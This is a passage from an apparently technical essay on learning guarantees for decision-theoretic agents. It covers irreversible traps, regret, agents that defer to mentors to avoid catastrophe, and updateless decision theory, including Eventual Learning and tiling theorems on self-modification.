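Like infra-Bayesian regret, the two conditions guarantee a minimum reward. The agent learns to earn at least as much as any option guarantees, and at least the average reward of any random or pseudorandom lottery. Oesterheld and colleagues show that computationally bounded agents can meet the conditions. But the conditions apply only in the limit, so the agent may bet badly on digits of π for an arbitrarily long finite time.

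When two such agents play each other repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the standard does not determine which the agents will reach.

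## Irreversible traps

A trap is a situation in which a finite number of actions permanently lowers the value an agent can still achieve. Most guarantees for learning agents hold only in environments without traps, because an agent that learns by exploring may enter one. If there are traps, learning can be impossible even when the agent has only two possible environments to consider.

### Two worlds that no policy can learn

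Suppose the payoffs are those of the running example, where one-boxing yields 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing yields 15 or 5. In world A, the box is full from round 2 on if the agent one-boxed in round 1, and otherwise stays empty forever. In world B, it is full from round 2 on if the agent two-boxed in round 1, and otherwise stays empty forever. After round 1 the agent can no longer affect whether the box is full, so it should two-box, which yields 15 per round if the box is full and 5 if it is empty.

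Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes in round 1. It is the same in both worlds, because the agent has not observed anything yet. Compared with the best policy for each world, the agent's expected loss per round from round 2 on is at least

$$10(1-q)\ \text{ in world A}, \qquad 10q\ \text{ in world B}.$$

The two losses add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. The payoffs of round 1 change the total by at most 5. Over T rounds, every policy therefore has regret of at least 5(T − 1) − 5 in one of the worlds, so no policy has sublinear regret in both. The agent finds out in round 2 which world it is in, but by then it can't use the knowledge.

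*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the same argument for an agent with two acts, one of which leads to a reward of 0 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Neither version includes a predictor, but the proof also works if a predictor responds to the policy. Suppose the predictor reads q before round 1 and fills each later box with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B. Two-boxing earns 5 + 10q per round in A and 15 − 10q in B, so the expected losses are the same as before.

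### How the standards treat an agent in a trap

A Bayes-optimal policy still exists. If the agent assigns world A a probability of 0.7, it one-boxes in round 1 and expects 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 per round afterwards. No policy has a higher expected payoff, although the agent has a 30% chance of ending up in the bad branch.

A Bayes-optimal agent may also never explore. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two cases it faces. In one, an unforgiving predictor fills the box until the agent first two-boxes and leaves it empty from then on. In the other, the box is always full. As long as the agent one-boxes, it gets 10 per round in both cases and learns nothing. Two-boxing once reveals which case it is in, but from then on the agent gets 15 per round if the box is always full and only 5 if the predictor is unforgiving. A patient agent therefore tries two-boxing only if it considers the always-full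 box at least about as likely as the predictor. Otherwise it one-boxes forever, and if the box is always full, it gets 5 less per round than it could.

When mistakes are temporary, a test can lose only a limited amount of reward, so a sufficiently patient agent will run it for even a small chance of a permanent gain. With the unforgiving predictor, the possible loss is as permanent as the possible gain, so whether the agent tests depends on its prior, however patient it is.

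Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to take the risk. If the box is always full, always one-boxing has a gap of 5, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually two-box in that environment with probability 1. Until it does, the unforgiving predictor gives it the same observations, so it must eventually two-box there too. From then on it earns 5 per round instead of 10. It still counts as optimal because the criterion compares its reward only with what is achievable after the mistake. An agent that two-boxes with probability 1/t in round t, starting in round 2, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never two-boxing in the first 1,000 rounds.

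*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It proves that, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, the agent will with probability 1 eventually either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. An agent has this ability if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. The paper calls an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because it would have to be unable to do a great many ordinary things.

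The proof first shows that such an agent repeats every plan infinitely often if opportunities keep recurring. Suppose it stopped after n attempts at some plan. Some computable environment is identical to the true one, except that attempt n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. The agent's observations also fit this environment, where never trying the plan again is not optimal. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below 1% after 500 attempts at ε = 0.01.

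This argument assumes that the agent isn't already approaching the maximal reward, since an agent that is would have nothing to gain from further tries. But the conclusion holds without this assumption for the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and the agent with "expeditions" that Cohen and colleagues presented a year earlier. For weakly optimal agents in general, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur in a positive share of all rounds.

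One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. An agent that dismisses such possibilities as absurd from the start escapes the theorem. However, the unforgiving predictor and the always-full box produce the same result with only two environments, neither of which is absurd. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring.

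Policy regret counts the whole loss from a trap, so no policy can keep it sublinear in both world A and world B. External regret excludes this loss because it holds the contents of the boxes fixed. An agent that always two-boxes in world A has no external regret in any round, but earns 5 per round when it could have earned 15. Plaut and colleagues find the same defect in definitions of regret that compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent has reached. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

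Ratifiability doesn't measure the loss either. Bell and colleagues' theorem about learners that settle on ratifiable policies covers only states the learner visits infinitely often, and no learner returns to round 1. If the predictor reads q in world A, ratifiability even favours the trap. Two-boxing is better by 5 at any given q, as in the running example, so the only ratifiable policy two-boxes from the start and earns 5 per round.

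Incomplete hypotheses help only by lowering the target. The hypothesis "this is world A or world B" guarantees an average of 10 per round after round 1, which an agent can achieve by tossing a coin in round 1. If A and B are separate hypotheses, each guarantees 15, and the agent can't meet both guarantees.

### Environments that allow recovery

A common way to restore learning is to assume that the states are communicating, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, consider this stronger than necessary, because the agent only needs to be able to get back to a high reward from any state, and the environment need not have recognisable states at all.

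Their condition, value-stability, compares two people. The first has acted badly for k steps and then learns what the environment is. The second has acted optimally from the beginning. In a value-stable environment, the first can catch up with the second except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. If R* is the second person's expected reward over the next n steps, and R the first person's actual reward, some policy must satisfy

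$$P\big(R^* - R > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon\big) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon)$$

after every history of that length. Here d(k, ε)/k must go to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite. The second requirement makes bad luck during the recovery increasingly unlikely.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in the class. In the deterministic case, the agent takes the first environment on its list that fits its history and acts as if it were the true one until its average reward is close to the best possible there. It then tests the first environment on the list in which a higher average is possible. If the agent doesn't get the higher reward, it rules that environment out. If it does, it returns to the first environment and tries to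 get closer to the best average there, alternating between the two until it rules one out. Because the agent can recover from each trial while losing little reward, the trials do not lower its long-run average.

Every Markov decision process with finitely many communicating states is value-stable, and some environments with infinitely many states are too. In one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, the agent starts at the first of an infinite row of slot machines. It can play the current machine, move one machine up, or return to the first. After k steps, it needs only about √k steps to catch up with a suitably chosen optimal policy.

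Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, change the example so that the agent can go back only one machine at a time and only the first machine pays. An agent that has moved up n times then needs n steps to return. The best average is still achievable after any history, so the environment is what they call recoverable, but it isn't value-stable. For a countable class of recoverable environments, they prove only that some policy's average gets arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, and it may be much lower in between.

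Another example shows why an agent must be able to recover without losing much reward. Act a always gives a reward of 1. In the base environment, act b gives nothing. In each of the other environments, b gives 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total, where s differs between environments. To rule out all of these environments, the agent would have to keep testing b in runs as long as the total number of times it has taken a. Each test would lower its average reward in the base environment to at most 1/2. If it stopped testing, it would miss the reward of 2 in some other environment.

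### Predictors that forget

The unforgiving predictor is not even recoverable, because an agent that has two-boxed once can get at most 5 per round afterwards. A forgetting predictor leaves the box empty only if the agent two-boxed in one of the last m rounds. Its states are communicating, since any m rounds of one-boxing fill the box again. The agent gets nothing instead of 10 in each of those rounds, so it loses at most 10m in reward while recovering, whatever the history. The predictor is therefore value-stable.

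An agent can therefore learn whether it faces a forgetting predictor or an always-full box. It two-boxes in round 1, one-boxes in round 2, and sees from the reward whether the second box was full. If the box was full, the agent two-boxes from then on and loses only 5 from the test. If the box was empty, the agent keeps one-boxing. In that case it gains 5 in round 1 and loses 10 in each of the next m rounds, for a total regret of 10m − 5.

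With m = 10 this is 95, or less than 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds. The agent doesn't need to know m, but no single bound covers every m. If m is 10,000 and the agent runs for 10,000 rounds, the predictor might as well be unforgiving.

Suppose instead that two-boxing in round k empties the next k boxes. The agent can lose up to 10k while recovering, so this predictor is recoverable but not value-stable. An agent that tests two-boxing in round 1 loses only 5, but one that tests it in round 1,000 loses 9,995, and its average falls to about 5 by round 2,000. An agent that explores early can still learn to tell this predictor from the always-full box, so value-stability isn't necessary for learning. Ryabko and Hutter make the same point with the environments in which b eventually yields 2, which are learnable once the base environment is left out.

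They also prove a guarantee for environments that aren't recoverable. Under a suitable version of value-stability, some policy earns at least the average still achievable after the worst possible history. For the unforgiving predictor this average is 5. An agent gets 5 by two-boxing from the start, so the guarantee does not require it to stay out of the trap.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't test an act safely may still be able to learn by watching someone who knows more. Kosoy lets the agent delegate any act to an advisor and see what the advisor does and what happens next. In worlds A and B, one delegation is enough, because a competent advisor chooses the right box in round 1, which puts the agent in the good branch and reveals which world it is in.

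The advisor doesn't have to be very good. It must never take an act that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε of taking an act that is optimal in the long run. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It uses Thompson sampling and keeps each draw for a fixed interval, with two additions:

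1. Before each act, it checks whether the advisor might take this act under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the act is safe and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
2. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

Suppose the agent considers the unforgiving predictor and the always-full box equally likely. The advisor never two-boxes against the predictor, but two-boxes with probability 0.1 per round if the box is always full. When the agent draws the predictor hypothesis, it one-boxes without asking, since the advisor might one-box under either hypothesis. When it draws the always-full hypothesis, it wants to two-box, but it delegates because the advisor would never two-box against the predictor. If the advisor two-boxes once, the agent knows that the box is always full. If the advisor one-boxes 44 times in a row, the probability of the always-full box falls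 below 1%. An agent that drops hypotheses below 1% one-boxes from then on.

Delegating forever would not give low regret. If there are no traps, an advisor that acts at random satisfies both conditions for small enough ε, and an agent that always copied it would keep losing reward. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it uses the advisor mainly to find out what is safe. The bound on the agent's loss grows roughly as N^(3/2) with the number N of hypotheses, and the agent has to know in advance how patient it should be.

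A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does without it, but its agent only tries to avoid catastrophe. The agent's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these payoffs is its overall chance of survival. The agent never observes the payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do and generalise from similar situations. Using the mentor's action for a similar situation, instead of the mentor's action for the current one, changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

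These assumptions alone are not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own correct act. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it errs in about 450,000 rounds. Each error carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is less than 1 in 70,000.

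The agent can succeed if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. A class is simple enough if it meets the conditions that make ordinary prediction learnable, such as a finite VC dimension, which limits how many arbitrary patterns of acts the class can reproduce. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's acts, but it asks for help when it has not seen the mentor take the proposed act in a similar situation. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and asking for help limits the harm from each one, so the total risk goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. If situations vary along one dimension, the bound allows about 100,000 queries in a million rounds, ignoring constants. With ten dimensions it allows about 720,000, so the agent may need help most of the time.

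Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in this way. The following year, they showed that it could in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible acts. The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe needs no change. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the algorithm's guarantee holds for all admissible payoff functions at once. Some of these functions can represent the probabilities of moving to particular states, so the proof covers both where the agent ends up and how it acts there.

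| Guarantee | Possible environments | Compared with | Loss | Requests for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy | finite list, finitely many states | the best policy | average loss of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | situations with n dimensions | the mentor | total added risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T | of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithm |
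| Plaut and colleagues, reward | infinitely many states with n dimensions | the mentor | regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to a logarithm | sublinear in T |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, Kosoy's two powers are 0.1 and 10, excluding the constants. Plaut and colleagues' bounds cover much larger classes, but guarantee only that the agent does about as well as its mentor.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for all computable environments. The more Mentee expects to learn from deferring to a mentor, the more often it defers. In the limit, it almost never defers, and its future value is at least what the mentor could achieve from the same position. This comparison has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because a mentor could do no better from inside a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still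 destroy itself by generalising wrongly.

Mentee was tested in 20 simulated runs on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

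### Predictors that respond to the policy

None of these theorems is about predictors that read the agent's policy. Ryabko and Hutter's environments depend on past observations and acts, and Kosoy's Markov decision processes depend on the current state and act.

Some of the results still apply to a deterministic agent, because its acts reveal its act probabilities. To such an agent, a predictor that reads only those probabilities, up to the current round, looks like an ordinary environment. Ryabko and Hutter's policies are deterministic, so their theorem covers these predictors if the resulting environments are value-stable. The theorem guarantees only the best average reward that a deterministic policy can achieve, which may be less than a randomised policy could achieve.

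In the catastrophe model of Plaut and colleagues, an adversary chooses each situation after seeing the history. The bounds hold for every such adversary, including one that runs a copy of the agent's algorithm to calculate what the agent is likely to do next. But regret compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent encountered, so, like external regret, it leaves out how the adversary would have responded to the mentor's policy.

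A mentor's example can also mislead an agent if the danger depends on the agent's policy and not only on its acts. Suppose that in each round an unforgiving predictor permanently empties the box with a probability equal to the agent's chance of two-boxing. A mentor that always one-boxes is safe. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999 runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 per round, even in rounds when it acts as the mentor does. Kosoy's agent would avoid this danger as long as it kept the true hypothesis on its list, because it would then two-box only if the advisor did. But her theorem doesn't cover this case, because it classifies acts in each state as safe or unsafe regardless of the policy behind them.

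Delegation can't prevent losses that the agent's policy causes before the agent acts. Suppose a predictor examines the agent before round 1 and leaves every box empty unless the agent would one-box in round 1,000. An agent that would two-box in that round loses the contents of all the boxes before it can ask for help. The loss is as permanent as one from a trap, but it doesn't meet the definition above because no act caused it. To avoid the loss, the agent would need advice about its whole policy before the predictor examines it.

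## Learning conditions proposed for updateless agents

An updateless agent still counts rewards in worlds that its observations have ruled out, so a mistake in its prior can cost it money forever, as with Omega's two-tailed coin. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024), which discusses updateless decision theory (UDT), argues that we should expect this problem in any agent that starts out knowing little. To learn which world it lives in, an agent needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many worlds. But these include strange worlds, some of which may reward the agent for what it would do in other worlds.

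### Lizard World

Suppose the prior gives some probability w to Lizard World and the rest to Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward the agent if its policy on Earth is the one an updating agent would follow. On Earth the agent faces counterfactual mugging, where a policy of paying $100 on tails is worth 4,950 in advance. An updating agent would refuse to pay, so an agent that pays forfeits the lizards' reward. If that reward is L, the updateless agent refuses whenever

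$$wL > 4{,}950\,(1-w).$$

At Demski's figure of w = 1/2, any reward above 4,950 is enough. At w = 0.01, the reward must exceed 490,050. The agent can see that it is on Earth, but this does not change the result, because the lizards' reward depends on what its policy prescribes there.

The claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent's prior matches the problem description. Demski thinks a realistic agent would pay only if it learned that it faces this problem and nothing else in its prior affected the choice. Lizard World violates the second condition, and a broad prior may contain many similar worlds.

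In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader objects that any Bayesian agent can have this problem. For example, an agent that expects a god to reward it after death for not eating apples will avoid apples all its life. Demski answers that an updateless agent has both the god problem and the Lizard World problem, and that the second is harder to deal with. An updating agent drops Lizard World as soon as it sees Earth, but what it sees on Earth need not be evidence against the god.

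Another reader points out that anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward, might cancel them out. Demski concedes that he overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. He still expects that, under a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind, other worlds will often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does. Neither offers a calculation. Limiting rewards would help somewhat, because if no world can give a reward above a million, Lizard World changes the decision only if its prior probability is above about 0.5%.

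### When evidence does change an updateless agent's choice

Updateless agents respond to evidence in many problems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times while the agent watches. The next toss decides whether the agent owes $10 or stands to receive $100. Let h be the probability, given the demonstration tosses, that the agent will owe the $10.

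Suppose Omega checks what the agent would do after the same demonstration the agent saw. A policy of paying after that demonstration gains 100(1 − h) and costs 10h on average, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. If all n demonstration tosses land on the losing side, h is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the agent refuses once n reaches 10.

Suppose Omega instead awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent's choice after one demonstration then affects its chance of the prize after all the others. Paying after a given demonstration gains 100 × 1/2 = 50 and costs at most 10, both multiplied by the probability of that demonstration, so the agent pays whatever it saw. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on some information exactly when Omega uses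 that information in its prediction.

More generally, an updateless agent acts like an updating one in a branch (a possible course of events) if its actions there hardly affect the probabilities of other branches or the rewards in them.

The same condition matters when an agent is unsure what is valuable. In an example from the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent is equally likely to be in a world where only rainbows have value or one where only puppies do, and it can tell which. Filling the first world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the second with puppies is worth 90. Before the agent observes which world it is in, making whatever is valuable there has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, so the updateless agent follows the evidence.

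But suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the agent would make in the other world also has full value. Always making rainbows is then worth (200 + 0)/2 = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies have value. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors".

### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated on everything it observed up to step n. Demski proposes two conditions:

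- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by the standard of an updateless agent with prior Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each step t, the agent decides as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t) would, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

If f(t) is t/10 rounded down, for example, the agent decides at step 1,000 based on what it knew at step 100. Setting f(t) = t makes it an ordinary updating agent. Demski intends a slower rate, so that an agent can still learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin every week. A one-week delay is enough, because the agent uses its experience of Omega but not the latest toss.

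Learning-UDT implies Eventual Learning, apart from an initial period. Suppose an agent's decisions fit P₀ from step 5 on, P₁ from step 20 on, P₂ from step 60 on, and so forth. We can then set f(t) to 0 for steps 5 to 19, to 1 for steps 20 to 59, and continue in the same way.

The reverse implication fails when Omega uses a single coin toss for every week, as in the problem that opens Demski's post. On tails, Omega asks for $100 every week forever. On heads, it gives $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Paying every week is optimal under the prior P₀, and refusing is optimal under any posterior that includes the result. If the coin lands tails in week 1, an agent that follows Eventual Learning with f(t) = t/10 rounded down pays for nine weeks and then stops. No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT here, because it would eventually have to pay every week to fit P₀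 and refuse every week to fit P₁.

With a new coin each week, an agent that knows the rules and always pays satisfies both conditions, because no earlier posterior has been updated on the current toss. So Learning-UDT mainly restricts the prior, whose recommendations must eventually agree with those of every later posterior.

Demski writes that Eventual Learning and ordinary updateless choice together imply Learning-UDT. This needs a further assumption, because an act can be best by the prior and by all late posteriors but not by one in between. Suppose the agent sees two fair coins land tails, one after the other, and can then pull a lever every week. Each pull yields 1. It would have cost the agent 3 if only the second coin had landed heads, and it would have yielded 5 if the first had. By the prior, a pull is worth

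$$\tfrac14\times 1-\tfrac14\times 3+\tfrac12\times 5=2.$$

Pulling the lever has expected value −1 under the posterior after observing one coin and 1 under the posterior after observing both. An agent that always pulls the lever is updateless and satisfies Eventual Learning but violates Learning-UDT.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless choice can prevent learning in a way that seems bad, but he doesn't fully endorse the condition as a norm of rationality. He leaves open whether a suitably rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent satisfy Learning-UDT, and whether the agent could then learn to act optimally in a large class of problems that includes counterfactual muggings. He thinks the researcher Diffractor has made some progress on this. The LessWrong post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities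 without fully updating on evidence.

### Is it a mistake to pay forever?

Suppose an agent facing the single coin pays with average probability r. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, its weekly regret is

$$10{,}000(1-r)\ \text{under heads}, \qquad 100r\ \text{under tails}.$$

The two regrets are equal at r = 100/101, where each is about 99. Any other r makes one of them larger, so no policy has sublinear regret under both hypotheses. The proof resembles the one for the two worlds with traps, except that the agent now knows from the start that the coin landed tails, instead of finding out too late which world it is in. Pseudocausality is violated because the agent's reward under the heads hypothesis depends on what it would do after seeing tails, which has probability zero under that hypothesis.

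If the coin toss is instead a chance event within a single hypothesis, always paying earns 4,950 per week on average. No policy earns more, so an agent that pays forever has no regret. Policy regret therefore can't show whether such an agent has failed to learn until someone decides which uncertainties count as separate hypotheses.

Demski also considers treating the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega makes only five offers, the agent has $500, and it maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.1 million for paying three times and far more than the 250,000 for never paying. This assumes that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. If they each kept their $500 instead, the tails branch would have no reason to pay.

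Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes the division into hypotheses an explicit part of the decision rule. The agent takes what each hypothesis would get under an updating policy as a baseline and maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over it. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying makes the tails hypothesis worse off than updating would, so the agent does not pay. If they belong to the same hypothesis, paying is a gain. In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski notes that the approach reduces to ordinary updateless choice when there is only one hypothesis, and that a fine enough division makes the agent update completely. The designer still has to choose how to divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

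### Limits on dependence between branches

Demski describes two ways to make updateless agents learn. We can change the decision rule so that the agent eventually ignores its effects on branches it left long ago, as Eventual Learning does. Or we can keep the rule and assume that the prior allows only limited dependence between branches, which is the idea behind Learning-UDT.

He compares assuming limited dependence to assuming that there are no traps. Just as an agent can't safely explore if there may be traps, an updateless agent can't learn if its acts can affect another branch forever. It may therefore be reasonable to study how updateless agents learn when such effects are limited.

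In the single-coin example, suppose Omega's prizes and requests both continue forever, but on heads only the agent's policy for the first 50 weeks affects the prizes. An agent that knows this pays for 50 weeks and then stops. It has no regret under heads and a total regret of $5,000 under tails, which averages 50 cents per week over 10,000 weeks. With this limit, the two hypotheses form a learnable class, just as a predictor becomes learnable if it forgives two-boxing after a fixed number of rounds.

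Kosoy makes the same comparison in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. She considers perfect updatelessness incompatible with learning, because a learner must eventually move to something like a posterior. She thinks agents should rely on their prior about physics and learn about logic. She believes a no-regret criterion from her theory implies something like Eventual Learning, but she hasn't proved it.

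The obvious objection is that neither limit may hold in reality. Demski has an imagined critic argue that anyone who builds such a limit into a prior must explain why the world has it, or else is advising agents to be deluded. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that nothing in reality rules out the single-coin mugging or Lizard World. He also doesn't think the universe is free of deadly traps. A theorem that assumes such a limit, or assumes there are no traps, may be correct and still lead to bad decisions where the assumption is false.

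Demski suggests that the limit might follow from bounded computing power. Omega's simulation matters to the agent only if the agent thinks it is accurate, and a bounded agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. But a single general belief, such as "Omega predicts what I do every week", is enough to link infinitely many decisions to another branch. Demski would need to explain why bounded agents lack such general beliefs.

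Changing the decision rule has a different drawback. Before the coin toss, an agent that will eventually stop paying would like to commit to paying forever, so it has a reason to modify itself. The imagined critic adds that an updateless agent gives up reward in its own branch only for a good reason, which Eventual Learning requires it to ignore. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good, and an agent that is still working out which prior it should have can't assume that.

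One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that no general rule can tell safe updates from unsafe ones, because the environment might punish an agent for updating on anything, including on which prior it endorses. Demski thinks that an agent could still accept Omega's offer a limited number of times to keep some of the benefits of both approaches. The commenter agrees that this is possible across many decisions but insists that each decision forces a choice. Their main disagreement is about whether general theorems will help anyone decide how an agent should make this tradeoff.

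### Observations an agent cannot plan for

An updateless agent chooses its response to each observation in advance, which works only for observations it can list, such as "the box is full." We can call these plannable. An unplanned observation is anything that affects the agent's choice but has no entry in its plan. Most unplanned observations are results of the agent's own thinking, such as an estimate of how much a policy would earn.

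Choosing a good plan requires many such estimates. With 20 observations that can each take two values, a plan needs about a million entries. Describing how the act in each situation affects every other situation takes about a trillion numbers. The agent could add the results of its calculations to its observations and plan for those too, but this makes the plan larger, and working it out produces new results that the agent hasn't planned for.

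Unplanned observations are a reason to decide later. If U(a) is the value of act a, then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a)\big].$$

The left side is the payoff the agent expects if it chooses now, and the right side is the payoff it expects if it first learns the value of each act. Suppose one of two sealed boxes contains 10 and a long calculation would reveal which. An agent that picks a box now gets 5 on average, and one that finishes the calculation first gets 10. If the result is plannable, a plan like "take the box the calculation points to" also gets 10. Otherwise, the agent can expect more than 5 only by waiting for the result.

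Deciding later can be worse than committing now if the environment responds to the plan, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Waiting is better if, for each act, the agent expects its later estimate of the act's value to be at least as high as the value of committing to that act now. This condition fails when an opponent can see a commitment but can't predict a later choice. It also fails when the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable direction.

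Under one compromise, the agent judges the future consequences of its act by its current beliefs, but judges effects on another branch by the beliefs of an earlier self. This is the latest self that could still have made a commitment and did not yet know which branch it would be in. With the single coin, it is the agent just before the toss, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2 and the agent keeps paying, which Eventual Learning would eventually forbid. The agent can still stop paying if circumstances change. If it later needed its last $100 for something worth $20,000 to it, losing that would outweigh the $10,000 prize on heads.

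A weaker requirement is that the agent do at least as well as any plan that uses only plannable observations. An agent that fails this requirement would be better off ignoring what it learns by thinking.

### What the tiling theorem proves

In 2024, Demski's only answer to the argument about self-modification was that nobody had proved updateless agents immune to it. The following year, Demski and colleagues supplied results of this kind, in theorems they describe as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

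Their simplest theorem covers the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes Policy Fairness, which means that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour. For any policy π that involves self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy that behaves the same way from the outside without modifying anything. Policy Fairness then gives

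$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[u\mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi)],$$

so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a single calculation fixes every act and no later decision is left for the agent to trust.

Trust is not guaranteed for the older version, because it chooses single acts and can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, knowing each time whether it is the first or second choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with a probability above 2/3, it picks red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies. One theorem assumes that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good act by act. Demski and colleagues say that the theorem relies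 too heavily on this assumption.

Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

1. Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force further modifications.
2. Modifying a response has the same expected utility as pretending to modify it when the policy already prescribes that response.
3. The agent's estimate for "whatever act turns out to be best in combination" is at least as high as its estimate for the best specific combination.
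4. The agent is certain that the later act which looks best on its own is also the best one in combination with its best unmodified act now.
5. The agent knows that it will choose later acts by the same rule, though not which acts these will be.

Under these assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act. The proof starts with a modification that forces some later act. By assumption 2, this modification is worth no more than the best combination of an unmodified act now and any act later. By assumptions 3 and 4, that combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later choice to the agent's own rule. By assumption 5, the agent already expects to follow this rule, so it gains nothing by forcing the later act.

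The fairness assumptions exclude a counterexample that a commenter raised on Demski's 2024 post. A programmer's decision about what a machine will do may be correlated mostly with the decisions of other humans, while the machine's own decision a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other advanced machines. If these correlations affect the reward, fixing the act in advance is not equivalent to choosing it later, and an early agent might want to bind its successor.

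Demski and colleagues consider assumption 3 rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes unless the agent uses a special framework. They had not yet extended the result to agents that are uncertain about the outcomes of their own calculations. In *Coherent Care*, Demski is still looking for his next tiling theorem, and he considers the need to supply a prior a real drawback of updateless decision theory.

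None of these theorems shows that an updateless agent learns. They use the agent's own prior to evaluate every modification, so an agent that refuses to pay on Earth because of Lizard World can satisfy all of the assumptions and see no reason to change. Demski and colleagues expect that theorems about learning agents will still have to restrict self-modification, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time and so can't learn whether the change was a good idea.

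## Which standards can be met together

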